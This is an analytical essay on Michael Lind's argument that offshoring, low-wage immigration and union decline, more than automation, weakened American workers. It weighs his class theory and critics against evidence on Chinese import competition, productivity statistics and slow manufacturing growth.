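# Michael Lind's argument that talk of automation hides policy choices

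## Who Michael Lind is and the class theory behind his argument

Michael Lind (born 1962) is an American writer on politics and economic history. He argues that working-class people in the United States and similar countries have lost ground since the 1970s mainly because companies moved production abroad, governments admitted large numbers of low-wage immigrants, and employers broke the unions. He thinks technology did much less of the damage, and that the people who made these choices find it convenient to blame technology. Lind treats these people as a class with a shared interest, which he calls the managerial overclass. It consists of the university-credentialed managers, professionals and officials who in his view dominate business, government and culture.

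Lind began his career on the right, at the Heritage Foundation and as executive editor of the foreign policy magazine The National Interest, but broke with American conservatism in the 1990s. In 1999 he co-founded New America, a Washington think tank. He has taught at the University of Texas at Austin since 2017 and writes a column for the online magazine UnHerd. He set out his class theory in *The New Class War*, a 2017 essay in the journal American Affairs, and expanded it into a book of the same name (2020). He then published *Hell to Pay* (2023), on the suppression of wages. He is hard to place on the left or the right because he defends the New Deal and organized labor but also wants less low-wage immigration and a larger public role for churches. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Return of Class Conflict*, his work has become "essential reading for today's Trump-adjacent Right".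 In *The Myth of the 99%*, a 2020 article for The Bellows, Lind professed hostility to Trump's style of populism and complained that left-wing journals had denounced what he meant as a defense of the New Deal.

### Owners, managers and workers

Lind takes his class theory from James Burnham, an American Trotskyist who turned anticommunist and helped to found the postwar conservative movement. "I don't claim any particular originality here," Lind told Aaron Sibarium of The American Interest in January 2020. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham built on work by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who had shown that ownership and control are separate in large corporations. A big company has many shareholders, most of whom hold small stakes and may sell next month, so they are in no position to direct the firm. Salaried executives direct it, whether or not they own much of it. Burnham concluded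 that managers, among whom he counted technicians, civil servants and military officers, were displacing the old capitalists as the ruling class.

Burnham also expected private property to disappear, but it has not. Lind argues in the book that property has lost much of its meaning, because people who hold shares through a mutual fund or a house through a mortgage are owners in name only. He also cites in support the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, a liberal who disagreed with Burnham about nearly everything else but in 1967 described the same group as Burnham, calling it the "technostructure".

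Lind mainly adds an explanation of how the group holds together. Its members move between sectors, as when diplomats become investment bankers, generals join corporate boards, or executives sit on the boards of nonprofits. They have attended similar universities and come away with similar views, so business, government and the nonprofit world do not check one another as separate elites might. This requires no conspiracy, because people with the same schooling and interests tend to find the same explanations plausible, including explanations of why other people's wages have stagnated.

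Marx divided people into those who own the means of production and those who have only their labor to sell, which makes a salaried surgeon and a supermarket cashier both workers. Lind thinks this is absurd, and in *The Myth of the 99%* he offers a different account of class, which he says owes more to Max Weber. He argues that power takes political, economic and cultural forms, and that people exercise it mainly through positions in large organizations and less through personal property. Credentials give access to those positions, and they go disproportionately to people whose families already have them. Of Americans who received bachelor's degrees in 2007–8, 80 percent had parents who had attended college.

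In *Classless Utopia versus Class Compromise* (American Affairs, 2018), Lind defines a class as a group of families whose members tend to enter certain vocations and marry one another. By this definition, a janitor who wins the lottery does not change class. Bill Gates, the son of a prominent Seattle lawyer, did not change class when he became a billionaire either; he is an unusually rich member of the class he was born into.

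Lind also challenges the ownership theory using its own criterion. Among American households that own stocks, he reports, the top 1 percent hold 56 percent of the total, the next 9 percent hold 32 percent, and everyone else holds 12 percent. If ownership defines the rulers, then they should include the whole top 10 percent, not just the top 1 percent. This argument is less decisive than he suggests, because his figures also show a rather large gap within that supposed single class: an average household in the top 1 percent owns nearly sixteen times as much stock as an average household in the next 9 percent.

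Lind's better point is that when executives break a union and raise their own pay, telling the public that Wall Street forced them to do it may be an "alibi for self-enrichment by largely-autonomous managers". On his theory, the claim that automation made layoffs inevitable would be the same sort of alibi. But if shareholders really do dictate to managers, the Wall Street excuse is partly true. Lind's argument therefore depends on Burnham's thesis about control, and Lind grants that large shareholders do influence decisions in some firms.

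Lind admits that the size of the overclass is difficult to measure and uses degrees as a rough guide. About a third of Americans had a bachelor's degree when he wrote the 2017 essay, but he thought the holders of professional and graduate degrees were a better match, which puts the overclass at 10 to 15 percent of the population. The working class is the majority who have no university degree and live by wages. Most of them have never worked in factories. Even at the industrial peak, he told Sibarium, only about a third of the working class did industrial work, and the rest had service and clerical jobs.

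### The settlement after 1945

Lind wants to restore a balance of power between managers and workers, not overthrow the managers. He thinks modern societies cannot do without managers, and he told Sibarium that he would side with the managers if the workers ever grew strong enough to cripple them. In his telling, the balance existed for about three decades after the Second World War, under what he calls a settlement. Employers and organized workers shared power, and national governments acted as brokers.

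Its forms varied by country. West Germany put union representatives on company boards. Large Japanese firms offered many of their workers employment for life. In the United States the model was the "Treaty of Detroit" of 1950, a bargain between the United Auto Workers and the three big carmakers. No more than a third of Americans ever belonged to a union, but Lind holds that contracts in the big manufacturing industries set the pattern for employers elsewhere. Scarce labor helped too. Immigration was low, and social pressure pushed married mothers out of paid work, which raised the bargaining power of the mostly male workers who remained. (That second condition is one that few people would want to restore, and it makes the period a less comfortable model than it first appears.)

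Three kinds of institution supported the arrangement, one for each form of power. Unions bargained over wages. Churches had enough influence over the culture that Hollywood studios submitted films to the Legion of Decency, a Catholic body, before release. Local party organizations passed complaints from the county to the state and then to Washington. Lind does not claim that these institutions were admirable, since some union officials embezzled and some party bosses took bribes. But a person with a high school diploma and no money could be heard through them, and he doubts that opinion polls can replace them.

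Galbraith called what such bodies supply countervailing power, meaning organized power that can bargain with a large employer. Lind gives the example of a janitor who wants a raise from a company with 500 employees. The company can hire a replacement within days and will hardly notice the change, while the janitor cannot replace the lost wage. Lind says only "an ideological libertarian" would believe that the two are negotiating. If all the janitors bargain together, their threat to stop work becomes serious, and the company has a reason to talk.

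Lind uses the same janitor example to argue against the antitrust movement, which blames low pay on the size of corporations. If a court split Facebook into five companies, each would still be enormous beside one janitor, whose bargaining position would be no better. Lind also prefers collective bargaining to the other remedies, regulation and public ownership. He cites Samuel Gompers, the early American union leader, who distrusted regulation because he expected rich lobbyists to have more influence than workers in Congress.

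Lind thinks the settlement improved workers' lives by shifting the balance of power in their favor. In the 2018 essay he writes that the American working class of 1960 was much the same as that of 1930, only with more money, more leisure and better benefits. If he is right, workers could lose those gains when they lost that power, even without any new machines.

In Lind's account, workers lost power as unions shrank, churches lost influence, and the parties turned into what he calls brands that donors buy. Meanwhile, employers found they could replace expensive workers with cheaper workers overseas or cheaper immigrants, a practice he calls labor arbitrage. The date of the break is unclear. In the 2017 essay, Lind writes that the settlements shattered after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. In 2020 he told Sibarium that the new era began in the 1970s and "really got underway after the Cold War".

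The date of the break matters because Lind's explanation of why elites share power depends on it. He says they do so only because they fear revolt from below or rival states, and that the fear of rival states is much stronger. A government that may need its workers in a war has reason to keep them content. This explains a break after 1989 well, but not one in the 1970s, when the Cold War had more than a decade to run. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits, in a Washington Post review excerpted by Book Marks, objected that Lind never explains why the arrangement collapsed when it did. That objection seems right if the break came in the 1970s.

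Other reviewers worried about how such a settlement could be restored. Gregor Baszak (2020), in *Away in a Manager*, pointed out that if elites granted the settlement, cancelled it and must now be frightened into granting another, then workers play very little part in Lind's account. The Washington Examiner's *Michael Lind's class war* drew on Galbraith's own writing to argue that countervailing power requires a capacity to organize, and that the changes Lind deplores have weakened that capacity.

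### Is a degree a good measure of power?

The most serious problem with Lind's class scheme is that it divides the classes by education. The theory is about power, and a degree is a poor proxy for power. Many graduates are badly paid and supervise nobody, while many people without degrees own businesses, employ others and live well.

The second group is not small. In a 2017 article, the political scientists Nicolas Carnes and Noam Lupu looked at white voters without college degrees who had backed Trump in 2016, whom commentators were calling the working class. Nearly 60 percent were in the top half of the income distribution, and one in five had a household income above $100,000. Morris Fiorina, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, suspects that analysts define class by education partly because surveys measure it easily. Sociologists tend to prefer occupation.

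In *The Real Class War*, published in *American Affairs* in 2019, the journal's editor, Julius Krein, argued that the divide that will decide politics is within the elite, between people who live on capital gains and people who live on professional work. Since 1979, he reports, annual earnings of the top 1 percent have grown more than three times as fast as earnings at the threshold of the top 10 percent, and those of the top 0.1 percent have grown more than twice as fast as those of the top 1 percent. Krein describes scientists with doctorates living seven to a house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who are hard to see as rulers.

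Lind's account of who belongs to which class has varied somewhat over the years. In 2017 he assigned graduates of low-ranked colleges to the upper layer of the working class, but in *The Myth of the 99%* he placed schoolteachers with the professionals despite their modest salaries, because they have degrees and regard other professionals as their peers. His mother taught in a public school and his grandfather was a school janitor, and he says both would have been surprised to hear that they belonged to the same class. The Bellows published that essay and *The Double Horseshoe Theory of Class Politics* in the same year. In the latter, he split the overclass into a managerial elite, a professional bourgeoisie that often earns little, and a small business bourgeoisie, some of whose members never went to university.

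Lind's placement of owners in his class scheme has shifted even more. *A Response to "The Bourgeoisie Has Switched Sides"*, his reply to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, treats small proprietors and the founders of giant technology companies as a propertied class at war with the managerial overclass. Lind says there that such founders answer only to themselves. That is probably true, but it is awkward for a follower of Burnham, since ownership and control have not separated in those firms.

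In his most recent answer on the graduates, published in UnHerd in February 2026, Lind (2026) wrote that at least half of American professionals with degrees are only a "pseudo-upper middle class", an imitation of the real professional-managerial elite. The share of Americans with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 16.2 percent in 1980 to 38.7 percent in 2024, while only 19.3 percent of job postings in 2025 asked for one. He cites the St. Louis Fed's finding that one year after finishing, 52 percent of graduates work in jobs that do not require their degree, and that 45 percent still do after ten years. The ten-year figure is a little short of half, and it measures whether graduates' jobs require their degrees, not their income or power.

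Still, the answer is sensible, and it brings him back close to the original essay's 10 or 15 percent. The drawback is that if half of all graduates are outside the real elite, holding a degree does not give a person a stake in the policies Lind blames, or in blaming machines for their results. A graduate who serves coffee for a living has as much reason as the janitor to ask who chose those policies.

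## The argument that policy, not technology, weakened workers

Lind makes his argument in pieces, across essays, books and interviews from 2017 to 2026. Set in order, it has five premises:

1. Working-class people have lost pay and bargaining power since the 1970s.
2. The main causes were offshoring, low-wage immigration and the decline of unions.
3. Companies and governments brought these about by choice and could have chosen otherwise.
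4. Influential people have blamed impersonal forces instead, such as technology or the labor market.
5. That explanation serves the interests of the people who offer it, and it takes the choices out of politics, because nobody can vote against a force of nature.

A reader can accept premises 1 to 3, which are economic history, and still reject the other two. For example, employers may have broken the unions while economists made an honest mistake about why wages stagnated.

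Lind (2023) states the economic half of his argument most bluntly in *The War on the American Worker*, an excerpt from *Hell to Pay*. Worker power did not die because of globalization or technological innovation, he writes; it "was murdered by American business and its allies" in politics. Since the 1970s, companies have cut labor costs "not by substituting laborsaving technology for workers, but by schemes of labor arbitrage". Lind objects to treating globalization as something that happened to companies, because in his view companies did it. He does blame offshoring, and his 2018 essay for American Affairs blames globalization by name, but it calls the arbitrage behind globalization "corporate-orchestrated".

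### Moving a factory and automating it

Lind defined labor arbitrage for Sibarium in 2020 as profiting from differences between jurisdictions in the price of the same labor. A company closes a factory in the Midwest and opens one in Mexico or South China with the same technology. The new workers turn out cars or phones at the same rate as the old ones but earn much less, so profit rises without any gain in productivity.

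Suppose a plant has 100 workers who earn $50,000 each and together make 10,000 units a year. The owner can move it to a country where workers earn $10,000, or keep it at home and install machines that let 50 people do the work of 100.

| | Workers | Payroll | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 100 at home | $5 million | 100 units |
| Moved abroad | 100 abroad | $1 million | 100 units |
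| Automated at home | 50 at home | $2.5 million | 200 units |

Moving and automating both cut jobs at home, but only automating raises productivity. Before the costs of freight and machines, which the table leaves out, moving saves $4 million a year and automating saves $2.5 million. The owner will therefore move unless freight costs over $1.5 million a year more than the machines. Lind argued in his 2017 essay for American Affairs that arbitrage may even slow technological progress, because a company that can find cheaper workers has less reason to look for better methods.

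Automation also leaves workers in a better position to bargain than offshoring does. In the automated plant, 50 people still have jobs and each produces twice as much as before, so a union could bargain for part of the savings. If the plant moves to Mexico, it has no workers left at home to bargain. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, points out that a factory whose workers become twice as productive may instead keep all of them and double its output, if it can sell the extra units.

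Arbitrage through immigration works the same way. If the owner keeps the jobs in the country but replaces the workforce with immigrants paid $30,000 each, payroll falls to $3 million and output per worker is still 100 units. According to Chronicles, Lind also uses "arbitrage" in *The New Class War* to cover differences in taxes and regulations.

An economist who favors trade could reply that productivity inside the plant is the wrong measure. If the country gets the same goods for less, consumers gain, and the 100 workers are free to make something else. For the country, exporting wheat and importing cars is much like having a machine that turns wheat into cars. Lind knows this argument, but he thinks most people never got the better "knowledge economy" jobs its supporters promised. He also doubts that consumers got much of the saving, citing an estimate from MIT's Technology Review that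 making all of an iPhone's components and assembling it in the United States would add at most $100 to its cost. His distinction shows where a company's profit came from, but not how much workers lost or whether consumers gained more.

### Three hard cases

Lind argued in 2017 that globalization was a choice "enabled but not required by new technology". Technology still seems to be a cause of offshoring, since companies could not have run factories in China from offices in California without container ships and cheap telecommunications. Lind's evidence against this is that in 1902 the British writer John A. Hobson imagined Western investors moving manufacturing to China while people at home lived on dividends and service work. Hobson was writing in the age of steamships and telegraphs, so Lind concludes that the internet and the container ship cannot have determined the outcome. He thinks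 the technology already existed in the 1900s, and that the missing condition between 1914 and 1989 was peace among the great powers.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Hobson's forecast does not show that a company could have run such a supply chain at a profit in 1902. And if peace was the missing condition, then the explanation partly depends on an event that neither employers nor trade officials chose.

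Differences between countries are better evidence for Lind's argument. German companies have the same ships and phones as American ones, yet Germany kept strong unions, and Lind told Sibarium that its manufacturing is in many ways more advanced than America's. Cass adds that Germany, Sweden, Japan and Korea all use robots at far higher rates than the United States. If automation determined how strong unions are, German unions should be weaker than American ones.

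Threats are harder for Lind to deal with. He wrote in 2017 that managers escaped the postwar settlement by offshoring production, "or threatening to do so". Suppose the union in the example asks for $55,000 a worker. The owner says he would rather move to Mexico than pay that, and the union settles for $45,000. Payroll falls to $4.5 million, but output per worker stays at 100 units and job statistics don't change. All these figures would be the same if the owner had threatened to buy robots instead.

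Technology can weaken workers even if no one installs it, because employers can use it as a threat. Lind cites slow productivity growth since 1989 as a sign that companies were pursuing profit by means other than automation, but productivity would also grow slowly if employers used machines mainly as a threat. He could answer that the law limits how strong such a threat can be. In *Wage Suppression and the Fate of the Republic*, a 2023 interview with Jeff Schechtman, he argued that pro-worker laws will fail if companies can move production abroad, so he wants limits on offshoring. But he proposes no similar limits on machines, so even a union strengthened by his policies would have to bargain with an employer who could buy robots.

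The third difficulty is that if cheap labor delays mechanization, higher wages should speed it up. Lind openly accepts this, and he proposes no limit on automation because he wants more of it. In the 2017 essay he says that if high wages lead restaurants to replace fast-food workers with kiosks, making the kiosks could become a new high-technology industry. He told Schechtman that automated car washes first appeared after the Second World War, when labor was scarce, and that higher wages now would bring some "transitional unemployment". He expects growing demand for nurses, teachers and carers to absorb the people who lose their jobs.

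J.D. Vance has made a similar case, calling cheap labor a "crutch" that inhibits innovation. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Immigration, Innovation, and Half-Truths*, accepts that scarce labor speeds up mechanization but denies that this is a benefit. A child who breaks a window does the owner no favor, even if the owner then buys a better one. Inventors have limited time, and Caplan would rather they spent it on problems that cheap labor cannot solve. This is a good objection to the claim that Lind's program would make the country more innovative, but it is weaker against his main concern, which is who has bargaining power. Lind would consider a policy that raised janitors' wages a success even if it produced no inventions, though Caplan would consider it a waste.

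The kiosk example blurs the contrast between policy and technology, however, because policy affects the price of labor, which affects how quickly employers automate. If a cashier lost her job to a kiosk under Lind's program, both the policy and the machine would be causes.

Lind's most careful version of the claim allows for this. In 2018 he wrote that if the United States had had 100 percent tariffs and no immigration since the 1970s, it might have fewer auto workers "thanks to automation", but they would probably be very well paid. On this view, technology affects how many people an industry employs, while bargaining power affects what they earn. This claim is more modest than the one about murder and easier to defend.

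Lind made a larger concession when he told Sibarium that automation and rising productivity explain why most new jobs for the working class are in health care, retail and hospitality, where pay is poor and unions are rare. He said this shift "has contributed to inequality". Later in the same interview, he said the "real reason" for rising inequality was that employers had crushed the unions and low-wage immigrants had flooded the labor market. The two statements are compatible if machines pushed people out of factories and the lack of unions explains why their next jobs paid so badly. But unions were strongest in the factories, so if machines displaced factory workers, they also helped weaken the unions.

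American employers continued to substitute technology for labor from the 1970s on. In *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, published in Catalyst, Chris Tilly, a professor of urban planning at UCLA, calculates that inflation-adjusted value added per manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1974 and 1997. Some of the increase came from American factories making fewer clothes and more microchips, but Tilly attributes most of it to better technology.

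### The skills-gap explanation

Lind rarely accuses anyone of using automation itself as an excuse. Of the few passages in *The New Class War* and *Hell to Pay* where he does, the clearest is the sentence about technological innovation from the 2023 excerpt. He usually criticizes the skills-gap explanation, the claim that wages stagnated because workers lacked the education that new technology required.

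Economists call the underlying idea skill-biased technological change, which is innovation that raises the demand for specialists relative to ordinary workers. An essay for the Niskanen Center gives a typical account. Farmhands who lost their work to machines could take factory jobs without learning a new trade, but the industries that drive growth today have little use for "callused hands and strong backs". In this account, technology is the original cause, and it hurt workers because they lacked schooling. The remedy is therefore more schooling, and unions and tariffs play no part in the account.

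Lind most recently attacked this explanation in his February 2026 column. He accused business leaders of "pretending" that wages had stagnated because workers lacked schooling and skills, when the causes were offshoring, cheap immigrant labor and the near-destruction of private-sector unions. He says universities wanted more applicants, and politicians found that telling people to go to college required little of them and offended nobody. When he writes "far from being determined by technology" in the same column, he is discussing the growth of the college-educated class, not wages.

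In 2023, Sean Speer of the Canadian outlet The Hub asked Lind whether the loss of middling jobs was inevitable or chosen. Lind called the skills explanation "an alibi" that employers used while they crushed workers' bargaining power. He said auto workers worked long weeks for poverty wages in 1925 but were prosperous in 1955. Their skills had hardly changed, he said, but they had unionized.

The comparison shows that pay can rise a lot without more schooling. It does not show that unions caused the whole increase, because American factories also produced far more per worker in 1955 than in 1925. Cass mentions that Henry Ford doubled wages to $5 a day in 1914, long before any union organized his plants, which complicates Lind's version.

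Lind's stronger argument is that more education can change who gets the good jobs but does little to improve the bad ones. One janitor can take the advice to learn to code and earn more. If all janitors did so, offices would still need cleaning, and whoever cleaned them would earn a janitor's wage. Lind told Speer that only two of the ten occupations adding the most jobs require a bachelor's degree, and that a janitor with a doctorate makes exactly the same as one with a high school diploma.

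A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Lind, in *Hell to Pay*, treats skill and bargaining power as rival explanations when both can be true. Skilled workers have more bargaining power because they are harder to replace, and a worker who produces much more than he earns has a reason to look for an employer who will pay him more. The reviewer is right, but Lind could agree without losing much. He needs only to show that the decline in bargaining power was large and that employers caused it.

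Elsewhere Lind attacks different excuses. The opening chapter of *The New Class War* accuses the ruling ideologies of pretending that lasting social classes no longer exist. According to the publisher's summary of his *Hell to Pay*, the falsehood is the idea that "impersonal labor markets" set wages. Quillette's review of that book, *The Real Cost of Cheap Labour*, uses the word "automation", but to describe what mainstream economists believe, not to quote Lind. The claim that managers use automation as an excuse is therefore partly an inference from what Lind says about skills, markets and container ships. The inference is reasonable because in each case someone describes a decision as a fact of nature.

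### Ideology or honest mistake?

Influential people have blamed technology. City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market* quotes Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, who called technology's effect on the demand for labor "one of the defining trends" of the last 40 years, and The New York Times, which called automation "The Long-Term Jobs Killer". Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, quotes Barack Obama's farewell address, which warned of "the relentless pace of automation". Obama is a weaker example than Summers because he was predicting the next wave of job losses rather than explaining past ones.

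It is harder to say why people believed this. Lind wavers on whether the people who told the skills story were sincere. In the 2023 excerpt he calls it a myth rather than a lie, because the executives who benefit from it "devoutly believe" it. Yet the first chapter of the same book is titled "The Big Lie", and by 2026 he was describing business leaders as "pretending". To show that someone lied, one has to show that he knew better, whereas a charge of ideology requires showing that a belief spread partly because it suited the people who spread it, whether or not they were sincere.

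Lind has a little evidence that insiders knew employers had a wage motive. *Populism, Political Realignment, and the Professional-Managerial Class* (Kelley, 2021) reports that he quotes Robert Shapiro, a former economic adviser to Bill Clinton, who admitted in 2019 that employers in many industries prefer immigrants because they can pay them less. But one adviser's admission does not show that the executives who talked about skills were insincere.

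The evidence for ideology is better, and consists mostly of inconsistent arguments. Someone who honestly misunderstands the labor market should make the same mistake every time. Lind complained to Schechtman that "we're always told" that markets set wages, but never that they set dividends or the salaries of chief executives. He told Speer that the establishment says immigrants do not compete with native workers, but also says that wages and prices would rise without immigrants. Cass has noticed economists who blame technology for reducing the demand for workers and then complain of labor shortages. These examples would be more convincing if Lind or Cass named a person who had said both things, since different members of the establishment may disagree with each other.

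Cass, who has hosted Lind on his podcast, also argues from timing. In *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it's to help you* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), he noted that economists and policymakers used to reassure workers who feared machines. After presiding over decades of decline in the labor market, he wrote, they were "delighted to have a scapegoat". By Cass's figures, productivity growth had fallen from 2.1 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 to 0.7 percent a year between 2010 and 2015, so machines seemed to be replacing fewer people just as experts began to blame them. If experts changed their minds while the evidence was moving the other way, it is fair to suspect a motive.

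The historian Jason Resnikoff (2022), in *Labor's End*, goes further than either of them and treats "automation" as an ideology. According to Tilly's review in Catalyst, Resnikoff traces the word to a Ford vice president in 1946. Executives promised that machines would soon abolish manual labor, while they sped up the line, broke skilled jobs into simpler ones and moved work to places with lower wages. Once people believed that factory work was about to disappear, they had little reason to fight over how employers organized it. This is the clearest account of how an explanation can remove a choice from political debate, as Lind's fifth premise requires.

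But many of the believers had nothing to gain. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, accepted that automation was coming and asked for retraining and a fair share of the proceeds. The radical students of the 1960s tried to organize the masses of workers they believed machines had displaced, but could not find them. This does not refute Resnikoff, because an ideology can spread well beyond the people it serves, though it does mean that checking whether believers profit from an idea is not enough to identify it as an ideology.

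Resnikoff's history also poses a problem for Lind because it covers the 1940s to the 1970s, when, by Lind's account, unions were strong and the class settlement was working. If employers were already using talk of automation to hide harder work and workers' loss of power, then that period was worse for workers than Lind suggests. Tilly thinks Resnikoff goes too far by implying that the new machines hardly raised efficiency. Output per manufacturing worker did more than double between 1947 and 1974.

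Cass and Lind agree that technology is a convenient excuse, but disagree about what it conceals. Cass blames weak investment, slow productivity growth and cheap imports, as well as workers' lack of power. He also thinks pay grew faster at the top than in the middle mainly because productivity did, and he denies that high earners took more than their fair share. This view is close to the theory of wages that Lind calls a myth.

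## What the evidence says about machines, trade, immigration and unions

Lind's first premise is that working-class people have lost pay and bargaining power since the 1970s, but his own figures show that earnings rose. According to the Cato Institute review of *Hell to Pay*, he reports 40-year increases of 63.2 percent at the 95th percentile, 15.1 percent at the median and 3.3 percent at the 10th percentile. The median increase works out to about 0.35 percent a year, which is very slow. The reviewer complains that Lind gives no source for these numbers and points out that earnings depend on hours worked as well as hourly pay.

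Lind also cites an American Compass index, according to which a typical man had to work 30 weeks in 1985 to keep a family of four in middle-class comfort, and 53 weeks in 2018. The reviewer prefers the work of Winship and Horpedahl, who criticized the index's method and found that earnings had risen substantially. He calls Lind's premise "questionable if not just plain wrong".

This is a fair objection to talk of a low-wage crisis. But Lind also claims that workers have lost power, and a worker can earn a little more than her mother did while having much less ability to bargain. In his New Left Review essay, Aaron Benanav points out that average wages have grown more slowly than productivity, that median wages have grown more slowly than average ones, and that labor's share of national income has fallen for decades. Either weaker bargaining or machines that made workers easier to replace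 would produce this pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell which was responsible.

### Trade with China

The best evidence for Lind concerns imports from China. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties where people both live and work. They compared what happened to jobs between 1990 and 2007 in zones that made goods China began to export in huge quantities, such as furniture, toys and clothing, with what happened in zones that did not.

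A simple comparison could mislead, because Americans may have imported more of a product for domestic reasons, such as a housing boom. The authors therefore predicted each zone's exposure from China's sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries. If sales of Chinese furniture were also rising in Germany and Japan, the cause was probably in China. They also checked whether the exposed zones had already been losing factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, and found little sign of it.

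"The China Syndrome," a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age Americans employed in factories by about 0.6 percentage points. Applied to all the growth in Chinese imports, this would explain 44 percent of the fall in that share from 1990 to 2007. The three economists considered that figure too high, because only about half of the variation in imports came from changes in China's ability to supply them. Their cautious estimate was 21 percent for the whole period, or about 1.5 million jobs, and 26 percent for 2000–2007.

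Comparing places shows that exposed zones did worse than others, but even the cautious national estimate depends on the assumption that the other zones did not gain what the exposed ones lost. According to a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, later studies that correct various problems tend to cut the estimated effect by more than half. A cut of that size would leave Chinese competition responsible for perhaps a tenth of the decline.

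The study fits Lind's second premise better than his third. Its method isolates the part of the import growth that began with changes in China, where the government let private markets expand and more than 150 million people moved from the countryside to the cities. American managers did not choose those changes, and an American furniture maker that closed because a Chinese rival undercut it was not practicing labor arbitrage.

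American policy did make a difference. In a later essay, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) wrote that two decisions had helped China's rise as an exporter: the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Governments could have decided otherwise, and they could have done more for the people who lost their jobs. In the exposed zones, disability payments per head rose more than thirty times as much as payments from the federal program for workers displaced by trade.

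The effect of Lind's favorite example, the company that shuts a plant in the Midwest and opens one in Mexico, is much harder to measure. Autor and colleagues explained in 2013 that Mexico's exports grew largely because American firms were outsourcing there, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the imports from whatever led the firms to move. They also tested whether factory employment fell faster in places with more jobs that could be done from abroad, and found no such relationship. Because that test measures which jobs could move rather than which did, it doesn't show that offshoring was harmless. Still, Lind has better evidence for damage from Chinese competition than from American companies relocating.

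A follow-up, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), tracked individual workers as well as places by linking employers' records to census data for 2000 to 2019. In a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average, manufacturing had lost the equivalent of one in seven of its workers by 2019, and the losses were still growing. After 2010, other industries more than made up for these losses, and exposed places ended with more jobs than otherwise expected. But their populations grew even faster, and the share of working-age adults with a job, which was 1.4 percentage points lower after a decade, was still about one point lower in 2019.

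The new jobs mostly went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. Former factory workers were more likely to stop working or to take worse-paid jobs, and less likely to find work in another area. More than 95 percent of the net gain in jobs went to college graduates. Much of the new work was in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, which pay a given worker less than other industries do. Lind conceded more than he had to when he told Sibarium that automation had pushed working-class employment into hospitality, health care and retail, since trade pushed it in the same direction.

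### Did productivity destroy the factory jobs?

People most often counter this evidence with an estimate from Ball State University in Indiana. *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj 2015) attributed almost 88 percent of recent factory job losses to productivity growth. In a Ball State column, Michael Hicks gave a figure of 87 percent for 2000–2010 and blamed trade deficits for almost none of the losses. Inside INdiana Business reported that he cited the estimate in 2016 against presidential candidates who said that bad policies were sending jobs to Mexico, as Lind's fourth premise would predict.

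The study calculates how many workers the later year's output would have required if output per worker had not grown, and counts the difference from actual employment as jobs lost to productivity. The economist Douglas Campbell (2017), in a blog post with almost the same title as the study, objected to starting the calculation in 2000. Applied to the years from 1987 to 2000, the same method implies that factory employment would have risen 60 percent without productivity growth. Yet American factories employed about 17 million people in both 1991 and 2000. Employment then fell to 13.9 million by 2007 while productivity growth, if anything, slowed, so something else must have changed.

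Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center, has argued that the productivity figures are misleading for two reasons. The first is that government statisticians count a faster computer as more output, so an industry that sells the same number of better machines appears to have become far more productive. Benanav reports that measured productivity in computers and electronics grew by over 10 percent a year between 1987 and 2011, against about 2 percent in the rest of manufacturing. Faster chips do not explain job losses in other industries, such as furniture.

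Houseman's other reason is offshoring. Suppose a plant has 100 workers and sells $8 million of goods a year. Fifty workers make parts worth $2 million, and the other 50 assemble them, adding $6 million. Leaving other costs aside, output per worker is $80,000. The company then closes the parts department and buys identical parts abroad for $1.2 million. The 50 assemblers still add $6 million, so output per worker is now $120,000, though nobody is working faster.

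The error grows if statisticians miss the drop in the price of parts. They see the plant's spending on parts fall from $2 million to $1.2 million, conclude that it is using fewer parts, and add the $800,000 difference to the assemblers' output. Measured output is then $6.8 million, or $136,000 per worker. At the old rate of $80,000 per worker, that output would have needed 85 people, so a calculation like Ball State's would attribute 35 of the 50 lost jobs to higher productivity. In fact all 50 jobs went abroad, so what Lind calls labor arbitrage looks like automation in the data.

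None of this rules out job losses from real productivity growth, and Houseman's argument does not provide a figure to replace the 88 percent. The Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*, a summary of one of her talks, reports her view that industries competing with Chinese imports lost many jobs, while in industries with easily automated tasks the kind of jobs changed but not the number.

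The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, by contrast overstates the effect of trade. It calculates that growing trade deficits eliminated 3.6 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, and blames later losses on the collapse of output in the recession. But factory employment fell by only about 3.2 million between 2000 and 2007, so the institute attributes more than the whole net decline to trade. Autor and colleagues' cautious estimate of the jobs lost to Chinese competition in those years was just under a million.

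### Slow growth as a rival explanation

Benanav thinks both camps have asked the wrong question. He starts from the identity that an industry's employment growth equals its output growth minus its productivity growth. In French manufacturing between 1950 and 1973, output grew 5.9 percent a year and productivity 5.2 percent, so employment grew 0.7 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, machines were improving more slowly, with productivity growing 2.7 percent a year, but output growth had slowed even more, to 0.9 percent, so factories steadily shed workers.

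He attributes the slowdown to too many factories worldwide. After the war the United States shared its technology with West Germany, Japan and other anti-communist allies, and they began to export. More countries followed, crowding the market, and prices fell, then profits, then investment. World manufacturing output grew 7.1 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, 3 percent between 1980 and 2007, and 1.6 percent between 2007 and 2014. Since no other sector drove growth as manufacturing had, demand for labor weakened across the whole economy, and workers with many rivals for their jobs could not press for higher pay.

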